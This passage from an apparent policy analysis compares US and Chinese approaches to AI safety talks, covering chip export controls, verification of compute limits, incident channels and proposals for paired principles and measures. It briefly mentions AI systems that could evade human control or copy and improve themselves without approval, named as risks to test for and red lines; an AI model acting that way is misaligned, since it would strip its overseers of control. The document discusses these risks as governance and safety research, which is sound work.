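| Action Plan, 2025 | China | AI in general | Share information on safety threats and prepare emergency responses |

None of the five provides for inspections or penalties, so counting their clauses would be of little use. A text can contain 20 requests worded so that nobody could be caught breaking them. The Political Declaration has the clearest instructions for officials, which fits the usual view of American practice. But the Chinese Action Plan contains the request closest to the 2026 incident channel, and it came out more than a year before the two governments agreed to set up that channel.

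The two American texts and the four-month interval between the two UN resolutions suggest that general language can also result from the need for broad support. A government that wants the support of 50 or 150 others has to leave out whatever any of them would refuse to accept. The American drafters needed that support, so they wrote the kind of general text that Americans often criticise in talks with China.

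In domestic AI policy, the usual contrast is partly reversed, with the United States stating principles and China setting specific requirements. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents from governments and companies in the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. On transparency, they cite an American risk framework that treats it as the basis of accountability, and a Chinese safety standard that requires developers to disclose particular information about their models. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI. They also excluded international declarations, so their results are evidence of how each government regulates its own companies, not of how it negotiates.

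### Partner, leverage and subject

Missile launch notices are the best test of whether China's approach depends on its partner, because the subject and the Chinese government stay the same. China sends these notices to Russia under a detailed agreement. It has no such arrangement with India, and it has warned the United States of a long-range missile test without committing to do so again. A Chinese planner who fears an American first strike has much less reason to worry about what Russia learns from a launch notice than about what the United States learns.

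Leverage explains some of the other cases. China accepted specific American demands shortly after facing tariffs in one case and the threat of sanctions in another. But China also signed detailed agreements with India in 1996, which had no comparable leverage, and with Russia in 2009, which did not need any. Leverage may better predict which side takes on the obligations in a detailed agreement than whether the agreement will be detailed.

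The subject of the talks matters at least as much. In May 2012, Hillary Clinton and Dai Bingguo issued a list of 50 numbered outcomes from talks on diplomacy and security, including three joint customs inspections that year and a training centre for detecting radioactive materials. The *Joint Statement on the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (U.S. Department of State, 2012) also records plans for talks on five-year visas. When Dai agreed to an exact number of customs inspections, he was in his ninth year of negotiating with India over a framework of general terms for a border settlement.

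The two governments still differ in some ways. Chinese agreements with India often begin with the Five Principles even when the rest is practical, while neither the 1963 hotline memorandum nor the Phase One deal contains a similar statement. In talks between the two governments, Chinese officials have also been more persistent than American officials in asking for political assurances before military details. But this pattern comes from military talks with one country, and it would be stronger evidence of a national style if China treated Russia the same way.

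These cases can't show how common the exceptions are, because this section includes only cases that seem to contradict the usual description. Nobody seems to have made a fair count. That would mean collecting every agreement that both countries signed over, say, 20 years, and having readers score how specific each text is without knowing who drafted it.

The AI incident channel has features of both the subjects on which China has accepted detailed terms from the United States and those on which it has refused them. Trade officials negotiate it, and an accident at a port resembles a customs problem because a company, a regulator and a fixed form could deal with most of it. An accident involving a warship would raise the same fears as a missile notice. If the negotiating partner and the topic matter more than nationality, the two governments should be able to agree on a format for reporting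 port accidents well before they agree on one for accidents involving warships.

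## Why AI dialogues end in statements: the explanations compared

The two governments' different negotiating habits are one of at least five plausible explanations for why their AI talks have produced mostly general statements. Four others are unequal power, American controls on AI chips, the difficulty of checking promises about software, and rushed talks. All five could be partly true, but they predict different things.

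### What each explanation predicts

- If the clash of orders is to blame, talks should stall while the delegations argue over which kind of text to discuss. They should produce working arrangements once both sides accept one kind.
- If unequal power and unequal costs are to blame, each government should sign what costs it little. It should refuse what costs it a lot, unless the other side presses or pays it.
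- If chip controls are to blame, Beijing should hold back on safety while the controls last. It should give less when Washington tightens them and more when Washington relaxes them.
- If checking is the obstacle, the two governments should agree on details where each can see what the other is doing, and on general promises elsewhere.
- If the format is to blame, texts that leaders announce at summits should lack details. The details should appear once a stable team has had months to work on them.

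The prediction about power calls for caution because people draw opposite conclusions from the US technological lead. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told The Economist, in *MAD problem* (2026), that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. They remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and worry about a deal that would lock China into second place. But NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China strongly prefers arms control for AI, partly because it is behind and partly because it intends to cheat.

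Both could be right about different agreements. A country that is behind should favor a pause on the most advanced models if only its rival can build them, but oppose a cap that keeps each country's computing power at today's level. So the gap between the two countries does not by itself predict what Beijing will accept.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI also differ. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, puts China eight months behind in AI. But he expects it to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably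 see China as almost equal in models but far behind in chips.

### Chip controls on and off the agenda

American accounts of the 2024 Geneva talks focus on chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. McGuire recalls Chinese diplomats complaining about the controls. According to The Economist, people familiar with the talks said the Chinese officials had refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls.

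Linkage requires a refusal, not just a complaint. The Fudan scholars describe in-depth and professional exchanges about AI's technical risks, which could hardly have taken place if the Chinese side had refused to discuss the subject. Without a public record of the talks, it is hard to tell which account is more accurate.

Many American specialists want chip controls kept out of the AI talks. Brookings recommends this and also rejects using the talks to hold back Chinese models. McGuire wants the controls off the agenda too, but he would tighten them at the same time to widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects Beijing to accept limits on its own AI once it fears American AI enough to want both sides limited. His plan is also a form of linkage, even though chips would not be on the agenda.

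On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, warned before the September talks that safety could become another means of containing China, according to Jewish World Review. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times in July, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" because Washington would not compromise on technology or export controls. His prediction was close to the result, but that does not prove he was right about the cause.

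### Chips for safety

The most direct way to link the two subjects would be a trade in which Washington eased its controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese commitments on AI safety. Singer calls this "chips for safety" and thinks the United States should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby is more open to loosening the controls. He supported them in January 2023, but told The Wire China in 2026 that they had left China only about six months behind. He thinks loosening them is worth considering, but only if it secures an agreement that keeps dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. He had just spent eight days in China, where people raised AI safety without his prompting. He admits that this is thin evidence about the government, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate.

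McGuire replies to Mallaby that the controls will matter more as models need more computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, thinks a public campaign to deny China technology would make technical safety talks harder. Neither side has much evidence from negotiations, because Washington has never offered the trade.

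In the bargaining model, each side would also have reason to doubt that the other would keep its part of the exchange. The Fudan scholars call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue. Anyone in the trade can see whether a shipment has arrived, but a promise to train models safely is much harder to check, and it has to last for years. Washington would be giving up chips for a promise it might not be able to verify. Beijing would have to worry that an American president could stop issuing licences at any time.

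In practice Washington has sold some access to chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China in exchange for a 25 per cent share of the revenue, according to FDD (2025), another Washington think tank. The chips included Nvidia's H200, a powerful model but not its best. By the May 2026 summit, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The Fudan scholars report that Nvidia had not delivered any by then. They note that the Chinese side feared tampering, because the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and was reluctant to accept Washington's authority over the supply chain.

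If Beijing hesitates to buy the chips it is allowed to buy, access to them is a weak reward for concessions on safety. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that easing the controls was no longer one of Beijing's top priorities. It quotes the US Trade Representative saying that the two sides did not discuss the controls in May. Trump first said the subject hadn't come up, then said it had. Either way, Beijing agreed to restart the AI dialogue without any public promise to ease the controls.

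### A new chip rule on the way to Shenzhen

Chinese companies had commonly got round the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, his administration announced a rule against this. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their users. Exporters also need more licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

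The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its announcement, BIS (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department therefore helped write the new restriction while he was leading the AI talks with Beijing. Congress was also pressing for tighter controls. The House had already passed a bill on remote access, and senators were preparing tougher ones.

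Beijing objected the next day. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said such practices ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said they departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Pye described Chinese negotiators using general agreements in much this way. The published texts about respect and fairness contain nothing close to a chip rule, but they are broad enough to support the complaint.

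This was about as good a test of linkage as outsiders are likely to get. Washington tightened the controls, Beijing protested, and Xi still met Trump two days later. Bessent said the two leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But Xinhua's report of the meeting mentioned neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel, and Beijing may have held back on both because of the controls. The controls evidently did not stop the leaders from agreeing on a principle, but they may have made it harder to agree on details.

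### Why AI models are harder to count than missiles

A long-range missile is a large object from a known factory, usually kept in a silo, submarine or vehicle that satellites can look for, whereas an AI model is a file. If the two governments agreed to keep no more than ten advanced models each, inspectors could find exactly ten and still miss an eleventh on drives in another building. An engineer could also give one of the ten new abilities by training it further after the inspectors left.

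It is also hard to define what to count, as Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told Mallaby. A nuclear weapon looks quite different from a civilian reactor, but the same AI model can be used for good or ill, so a treaty would struggle to define the unacceptable uses.

Most proposals therefore rely on counting chips instead of models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of proposals and divide the work into three tasks: monitoring the chips governments have declared, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think current methods could handle the declared and new chips. At a declared site, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, repeat some of the declared work and, if doubts remained, have the power cut. New chips are traceable because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all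 advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

Hidden chips are the weak point in verification. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could do better. But a government that wanted to hide 100,000 chips could put 5,000 in each of 20 buildings.

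Research is even harder to monitor. Scher (2026), who writes for a California institute that has proposed halting work on superintelligence, cites a study of two leading models, one American and one Chinese, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The study found that around half of the innovations behind the models had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A data centre at the limit of satellite detection is more than 1,000 times larger. Scher considers clusters of eight chips effectively undetectable, although many ideas also need much larger tests to show whether they work.

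His 28 possible ways of checking include rewards for whistleblowers, permanent auditors in AI companies and automatic review of their code. He accepts that some are not ready. One of the 28 has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand an inspection of any site in another at short notice, though no member has ever done so.

Other researchers want to rely less on inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would store time-stamped digital fingerprints of all the traffic, and the owner would later have to show that its declared work matched them. This could reveal undeclared work without anyone opening the chips. But the fingerprints are only raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, and the other side would need further checks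 to know whether that use broke an agreement.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. Inspectors could start visiting sites now, but the visits need many people and leave gaps between them. Checks strict enough to catch an owner who is actively deceiving inspectors are not yet feasible.

McGuire calls any AI safety agreement with China "impossible to verify". Judging by this research, a limit on very large training runs at declared sites could be verified if both governments let inspectors in, though Koopmanschap and Barten did not consider whether the governments would agree to this. McGuire is probably right about small experiments and about what someone does with a copied model.

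Checking also means revealing information, and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to separate from information that helps to build AI. The magazine describes an option in which the two countries would agree on common tests and keep the results to themselves. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) found that talks about general matters, such as risk management and red lines, carry less risk of passing on useful technology. This gives American officials a reason to keep the talks general, even if they usually prefer to discuss details.

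None of this explains why the incident channel still lacks public details. A duty officer can test a line by sending a message. Accidents that the other side never reports are much harder to detect, but the governments don't need to solve that problem to name the people who answer the line.

### Short meetings and new teams

The official AI talks have been brief and far apart: a day in Geneva, eight hours in New York that also covered trade, and about an hour between the leaders in Shenzhen. According to the Fudan scholars, the second round planned after Geneva never reached the agenda once Trump took office. A Treasury team replaced the White House and State Department officials who had gone to Geneva. In China, AI falls under several ministries, so whoever leads the delegation probably needs the regulators' agreement before promising anything about testing models.

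Brookings worries that the delegations could be mismatched again. It mentions a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, and advises Washington to send both senior officials and technical experts. Trade officials led both sides in September, which solved the problem of rank but not of expertise.

More negotiating time does not always produce a more detailed text, though. The 2015 cyber agreement took about four weeks and still contained a specific promise, while the 15 years of unofficial nuclear talks did not produce a detailed text.

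### The cases side by side

The table compares eleven cases from these talks. "Leverage" means pressure one side could use to get the other to accept a text.

| Case | Order followed | Leverage | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: US–China targeting promise, 1998 | Principle only | Little | Very hard | A promise |
| Nuclear: US–China talks, 2023 | No common order | Beijing could stop the talks | Easy for launch notices, hard for no-first-use | One meeting |
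| Nuclear: China–Russia launch notices, 2009 | Promise in 1994, measure later | Little | Easy | A detailed system, still in use |
| Cyber: US–China agreement, 2015 | Specific demand first | Threat of US sanctions | Hard | A specific promise and regular meetings |
| AI: Geneva, 2024 | No common order | US chip controls | Hard | Two readouts |
| AI: Lima, 2024 | Principle only | Little visible | Very hard | One sentence on nuclear weapons |
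| AI: incident channel, 2026 | General phrase in May, measure in September | US chip controls | Easy to test the line, hard to spot missing reports | Agreed, but without public details |
| AI: Shenzhen, 2026 | Principle only | US chip controls | Very hard | A principle in one side's account |
| Trade: Phase One, 2020 | Details first | US tariffs | Easy | Detailed duties, purchases far below target |
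| Border: China–India, 1996 | General terms in 1993, limits later | Little | Fairly easy for large exercises | Limits on exercises, no troop cuts |
| Border: China–India, 2005 | Principles first | Little | Easy once they draw a line | Principles, no framework |

Four of the eleven produced detailed terms: the trade deal, the cyber agreement, the agreement with Russia on launch notices and the agreement with India on limits to exercises. The trade deal and the cyber agreement started with specific demands, while the agreements with Russia and India came after general promises.

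The explanation that the two sides clash over whether principles or concrete steps come first fits six of the eleven cases. In two of them, the 2023 nuclear talks and Geneva, the sides could not agree on what to discuss and made no progress. In the other four, both sides had accepted the same kind of text, and they reached detailed agreements. But in the remaining five cases, including three of the four AI cases, the sides also accepted the same kind of text and still stopped at a general promise or a bare commitment.

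Difficulty of checking does slightly better, fitting seven cases. It doesn't fit the cyber agreement, where the two governments made a specific promise that neither could check. It also doesn't fit the 2023 talks, since a launch notice is easy to check but Beijing never gave a substantive answer to the American proposal. The incident channel and the Indian border don't fit either.

The format explanation fits about nine cases, if the 2023 meeting and Geneva count as too short and the four leaders' announcements as too rushed. It doesn't fit the cyber agreement, which was too detailed, or the Indian border talks, which went on for a long time but produced little. Governments also hold more meetings when they expect to agree, so the number of meetings may be a result of good prospects rather than a cause of agreement.

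The explanation based on unequal burdens fits the most cases, perhaps ten. China accepted demanding obligations in 2015 and 2020, when Washington was threatening or imposing penalties. It agreed to give Russia notices that were little burden, but avoided giving similar ones to the United States, which it feared more. The promises on targeting and human control were a small burden for everyone. The incident channel is the doubtful case, because naming a duty officer should be easy for both governments.

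Chip controls cannot explain the seven cases that don't involve AI. They fit Geneva well, but in the other three AI cases Beijing agreed to something, though never much, without getting relief from them.

### Few cases and tangled causes

Eleven cases are too few to choose between five explanations by counting. The cases also include only talks that people wrote about, so they are not a random sample. The score for unequal costs is inflated as well, because someone who already knows the result can usually find a cost that explains it.

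The explanations are especially hard to separate in the AI cases, which are closer to one observation than to four. Chip controls, weak means of verification and short meetings were present in all four, so comparing them cannot show which of these mattered.

Comparing cases that differ in only a few ways is more useful than counting cases. China has to notify Russia of launches, but not the United States. Its 1996 agreement with India limited military exercises but set no numbers for troop cuts, because India thought equal cuts would leave it worse off. Both comparisons suggest that countries avoid specific commitments that would burden one side more than the other, though China's friendlier relations with Russia could also explain the first.

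The Board of Trade is a useful benchmark for the incident channel because the same trade teams handle both. The board first met about six months after the leaders agreed to it. The channel is only ten weeks old, so it would be unfair to call it a failure before the spring of 2027. If it still has no agreed staff or definitions by then, the format will not be a good explanation for the delay.

The stronger claim about the mismatch needs a pair of cases that differ only in the order of work, and no such pair exists. The incident channel could provide a close substitute. If the two sides exchange drafts but stop because Beijing first wants a promise about how reports will be used and Washington first wants a reporting form, the main cause will be their disagreement over order. If they stop because Beijing asks for chips in return, the main cause will be linkage. If they get the channel working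 but never agree to limit or inspect any AI training, the difficulty of checking compliance will look like the more serious obstacle.

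## Proposals for joining principles and practical measures

In 2026, American and Chinese researchers proposed several ways for the two governments to avoid arguing over what to settle first. Some proposals would combine principles and practical measures in one package. Others would do without agreements, so the delegations would have no text to argue over.

### Acting separately and comparing notes

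In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would meet to compare methods. Neither would have to accept the other's principles or match its measures. Sheehan would welcome a binding agreement, but his proposal doesn't depend on one.

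The two sides might exchange ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. If that proved too sensitive, they could discuss testing in general terms. Chinese regulators could also explain how they have run compulsory registration and testing of models. Some techniques for testing a dangerous ability also help people build it, so Sheehan would share only those that mainly improve safety. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing, even with an adversary.

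Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other. An American official can't simply believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously". But over several meetings, the American can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk.

However, this design does not make anyone slow down. If careful testing would delay a model by three months, a government that fears falling behind still has the same reason to skip the tests. Better information could even make the race worse if one side learned that the other was testing very little. Sheehan answers that leaders who know nothing about the other side will assume the worst anyway, and that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He accepts that his approach may not be enough.

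### Technical exchange without negotiation

In an article for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander borrow Sheehan's idea of parallel action and describe the meetings in more detail. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to discuss a few risks: cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would share their methods for testing models before release and keeping them under control afterwards. Neither side would offer anything in return for a change in the other's conduct, and the talks would not even aim for shared norms. Red lines might come later, once the exchange had built some trust.

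This proposal reverses the Chinese argument in the nuclear talks that leaders must have confidence in each other before working-level officials can cooperate. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought that a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, suggested by the consultant Paul Triolo, was too ambitious for the next phase. Two months later the governments announced the incident channel, which has no red lines but still goes further than the proposal.

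A more practical difficulty is finding the right people to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who can test advanced models are not the people with the power to make decisions. The largest group of American government specialists works at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and companies submit their models voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days. In China, several bodies share the work, but none is an evaluator with clear authority.

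If neither government has a suitable agency, even excellent meetings between specialists may change nothing. Asia Society expects the two countries to need at least one or two years to build a layered arrangement in which experts compare tests, and diplomats and security officials provide the authority. As an example of existing capacity, it notes that the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models since April 2024 for the risk that they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

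Critics also worry that technical talks will give away secrets. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American research institute IAPS, distinguishes two dangers: teaching the other side how to build more dangerous systems, and revealing how capable one's own systems are. It lists subjects that carry little risk of either, such as lessons from outside audits of AI companies, national regulation, and ways to detect when a system is behaving abnormally. The paper is about unofficial talks, but officials could start with the same list.

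Some American arguments for the talks might put Beijing off, though. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking shows Washington where Chinese AI is going. She added that a country that cut itself off could not understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This is a good answer to Americans who think talking is pointless, but a Chinese security official could cite it as a reason to stay away.

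### Talking without signing

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, an article from a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the United States to talk but sign nothing. It relies on two precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and when Japan left the treaty system in the 1930s, the countries that had kept to the treaty had fleets designed around limits that Japan no longer followed. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building a huge weapons programme.

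R Street fears that an AI agreement could fail in either way, because inspectors could not tell a lawful research programme from an unlawful one. This is a serious objection to limits on AI models, and it is consistent with much of the research on verification.

R Street's advice goes further than the precedents justify, because both treaties restricted weapons, whereas an agreement on who answers a hotline doesn't restrict anyone's research. R Street praises the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, which the two governments set up by signing a memorandum with a technical annex. It also accepts crisis channels and voluntary norms. Its objection is therefore to enforceable limits, which leaves room for both a Chinese-style principle and an American-style procedure.

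One could argue against signing anything because signatures have not protected US–China channels very well. The 2015 cyber dialogue was based on a published agreement and the Geneva AI talks had no joint text, but neither survived a change of president. Still, with a written procedure, the next team can at least see what the last one agreed to do.

### Lists and principles from Chinese scholars

Some Chinese proposals begin with practical measures rather than principles. Xiao, at Tsinghua University, divides the work into three areas: misuse by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. She would start with non-state actors, and suggests categories of infrastructure that both sides would protect, a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and compatible ways of marking AI-generated material.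 For malfunctions, she would begin with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis mechanism later.

Most of this list resembles what an American negotiator might propose. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which she thinks let Washington shape much of the discussion. But she wants better political conditions too, including no new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The leaders met in Shenzhen despite Washington's new chip rule, which suggests that avoiding such measures is helpful but not essential, at least for a summit.

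Her colleague Sun Chenghao starts from the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi agreed in Lima. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he wants to extend it to Britain, France and Russia, and separately to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. He accepts that the two countries will not ban AI from nuclear command systems altogether, so they would need to agree on red lines within those systems. Sun's procedures would have to address risks in general terms, at least at first, because neither military will describe its warning software to the other.

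Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong opens with principles, each of which would restrict what Washington could do. Under reciprocity, China would share testing methods but would not submit to American compliance rules. Under bounded scope, the talks would cover high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and neither side could use safety as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Under openness, developing countries would have a say in global AI governance.

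The openness principle could easily slow bilateral work if measures the two countries could agree on alone, such as a form for reporting accidents, had to wait for the approval of 190 governments. But Beijing evidently does not insist on finishing the global work first. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to use the new dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua. He said contact through that dialogue was part of building the "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", so this general phrase now gives Chinese officials a reason to attend specialist talks.

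### Packages with a date

In a paired package, each principle comes with one practical measure and a date for carrying it out. The nearest published example is a list of five results that the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted from the September talks. The list, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks for both principles and practical measures but does not match each principle to a measure.

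| What the think tank proposed | What the governments announced in September |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | A channel for incidents, without details |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI | None |
| A working group on slowing AI development, with a date | A general AI dialogue, with an exchange due in November |
| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None |
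| A presidential statement on loss of control | None |

Three of the five items in the proposal are general texts, although Americans wrote it. The definition addresses a Chinese demand. In August, Chinese state television published two principles for the talks, and the first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The think tank would start with a narrow definition and widen it later.

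The governments announced versions of only the two practical items. One explanation is that the general items were much more ambitious, because they prepared for slowing AI development, which Bessent had publicly ruled out that month. A package built around a less demanding principle might have done better.

Packages also give each side more to withhold. A telephone line could be delayed for months while lawyers argued over a definition it doesn't need. To avoid this, the governments could give the line its own deadline and let it start even if the definition was late. But the side that wanted the definition would then have less to bargain with.

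A deadline helps only if people can see whether the governments met it. The US and China met their 2015 deadline for a first ministerial cyber meeting, but they have not confirmed that the AI exchange due in November took place.

### The ChinaTalk survey

Kimmel's survey of former officials and unofficial experts for the newsletter ChinaTalk could help negotiators choose a subject for a first package. The seven former officials had taken part in talks under Obama, Trump and Biden. Some of the survey's twelve topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

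Each person rated every topic from 1 to 5 on two scales. The feasibility scale measured the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China talks fail. The value scale measured how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Kimmel singles out five topics:

- nuclear risk
- using new models to close security holes in open-source software
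- stopping AI from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors.

The former officials gave only the first two topics a better than even chance of success. When feasibility and value are combined, software security drops out of the leading group, which then consists of nuclear risk and the last three topics on the list. The former officials thought those three more likely to fail than succeed, so these topics owe their place to their value, to the greater optimism of the Track 2 group, or to both.

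The former officials' lower ratings for feasibility may reflect their experience of suspended talks and unanswered hotline calls more than their views on AI. The Track 2 group may know more about what Chinese AI specialists would accept, but those specialists do not decide what Beijing signs. Small differences between topics mean little because each group has only seven people, and changing one person's rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points.

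Kimmel recommends a working group that begins with modest exchanges of information on weapons and non-state actors and becomes more ambitious later. Both governments would also ask companies and scientists for comments before the talks, as Washington did for the Board of Trade.

### What unofficial AI talks have produced

The best-known product of unofficial AI talks is a set of statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

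None of these red lines appears in the texts the two governments have since published together or in parallel. The scientists' other results are harder to trace. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of a Chinese state research academy, called at Davos for official AI talks to resume, and in May the leaders agreed to resume them. Sheehan proposed exchanges on testing in July, and by November Bessent expected to "exchange best practices" on testing models before release. The experts may have influenced the officials, or both may have responded to the same events.

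The common vocabulary for AI is also unfinished. The nuclear experts took years to build theirs, and in May 2026 Xiao still listed a dialogue on terminology among the remaining tasks. Kimmel gives the example of Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI, which could mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, says that unofficial talks need more technical people. But Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and she wants safe venues in third countries or online. She worries that taking part could make it harder for a researcher to travel later. She also thinks experts already understand many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political.

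Kyle Chan of Brookings draws a similar conclusion in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thinks even limited official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have approved the subject. He would start with "selective sharing", in which each side discusses a few incidents, perhaps using only public information, before negotiating what governments must disclose. At the same event, James Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now and suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead.

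### One package worked through

AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors are a good subject for a small package. Xiao would start there, Bessent has named powerful models in the hands of non-state actors as a main concern, and neither government would have to limit its own forces. Here is a possible timetable:

| Part | What the governments would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Promise not to knowingly let private groups use AI from their territory to attack the other country's hospitals, ports or power grids | Day 1 |
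| Contact list | Name two offices each, with deputies and numbers that someone answers day and night | Day 14 |
| Test message | Send a made-up warning, which the other side acknowledges within an hour and answers within a day | Day 30 |
| Review | Compare the results and decide on the next pair | Day 90 |

Suppose a gang in a third country uses an AI agent to lock a Texas hospital's records and sends its commands through a rented server in Guangzhou. The American office sends the Chinese office the server's address and the times of the commands. The Chinese office acknowledges the message, checks and disconnects the server, and reports back the next day. The principle gives the Chinese officer a reason to act without first asking whether helping the Americans is politically safe. If the gang attacked a hospital in Shenzhen through a server in Virginia, the American office would have the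 same duty.

Beijing or Washington could still call its own hackers a private gang, and proving that either government acted "knowingly" would be as hard as under the 2015 agreement. The contact list reduces the problem by giving each side something simpler to judge. The American office only has to check whether the Guangzhou server stays online after the warning, without proving who rented it.

If the principle covered "harmful information" as well as attacks on computer systems, Beijing could use it to demand that Washington silence Chinese dissidents. If it covered the release of open models, Washington could use it to restrict Chinese companies. Leaving out both subjects would disappoint people in each capital but make the principle much easier to accept.

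One test would prove little, so the two sides could hold five before the review, each at an unannounced hour. An office that answered only half its messages on time would have about a 3 per cent chance of passing all five. Five passes would be good evidence that the office had enough staff, though not that it would answer during a crisis over Taiwan.

If the tests went well, the next pair could combine a shared form for reporting accidents with a promise not to use the reports as grounds for sanctions. Beijing would get the assurance it wanted before it had to report anything embarrassing, and Washington would already know that someone in Beijing answered the messages. If the tests went badly, each side would have risked only one narrow promise and a few telephone numbers. The governments could then repair the line or stop there, even if the package was in the action plan that Trump and Xi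 agreed in Shenzhen to draw up.
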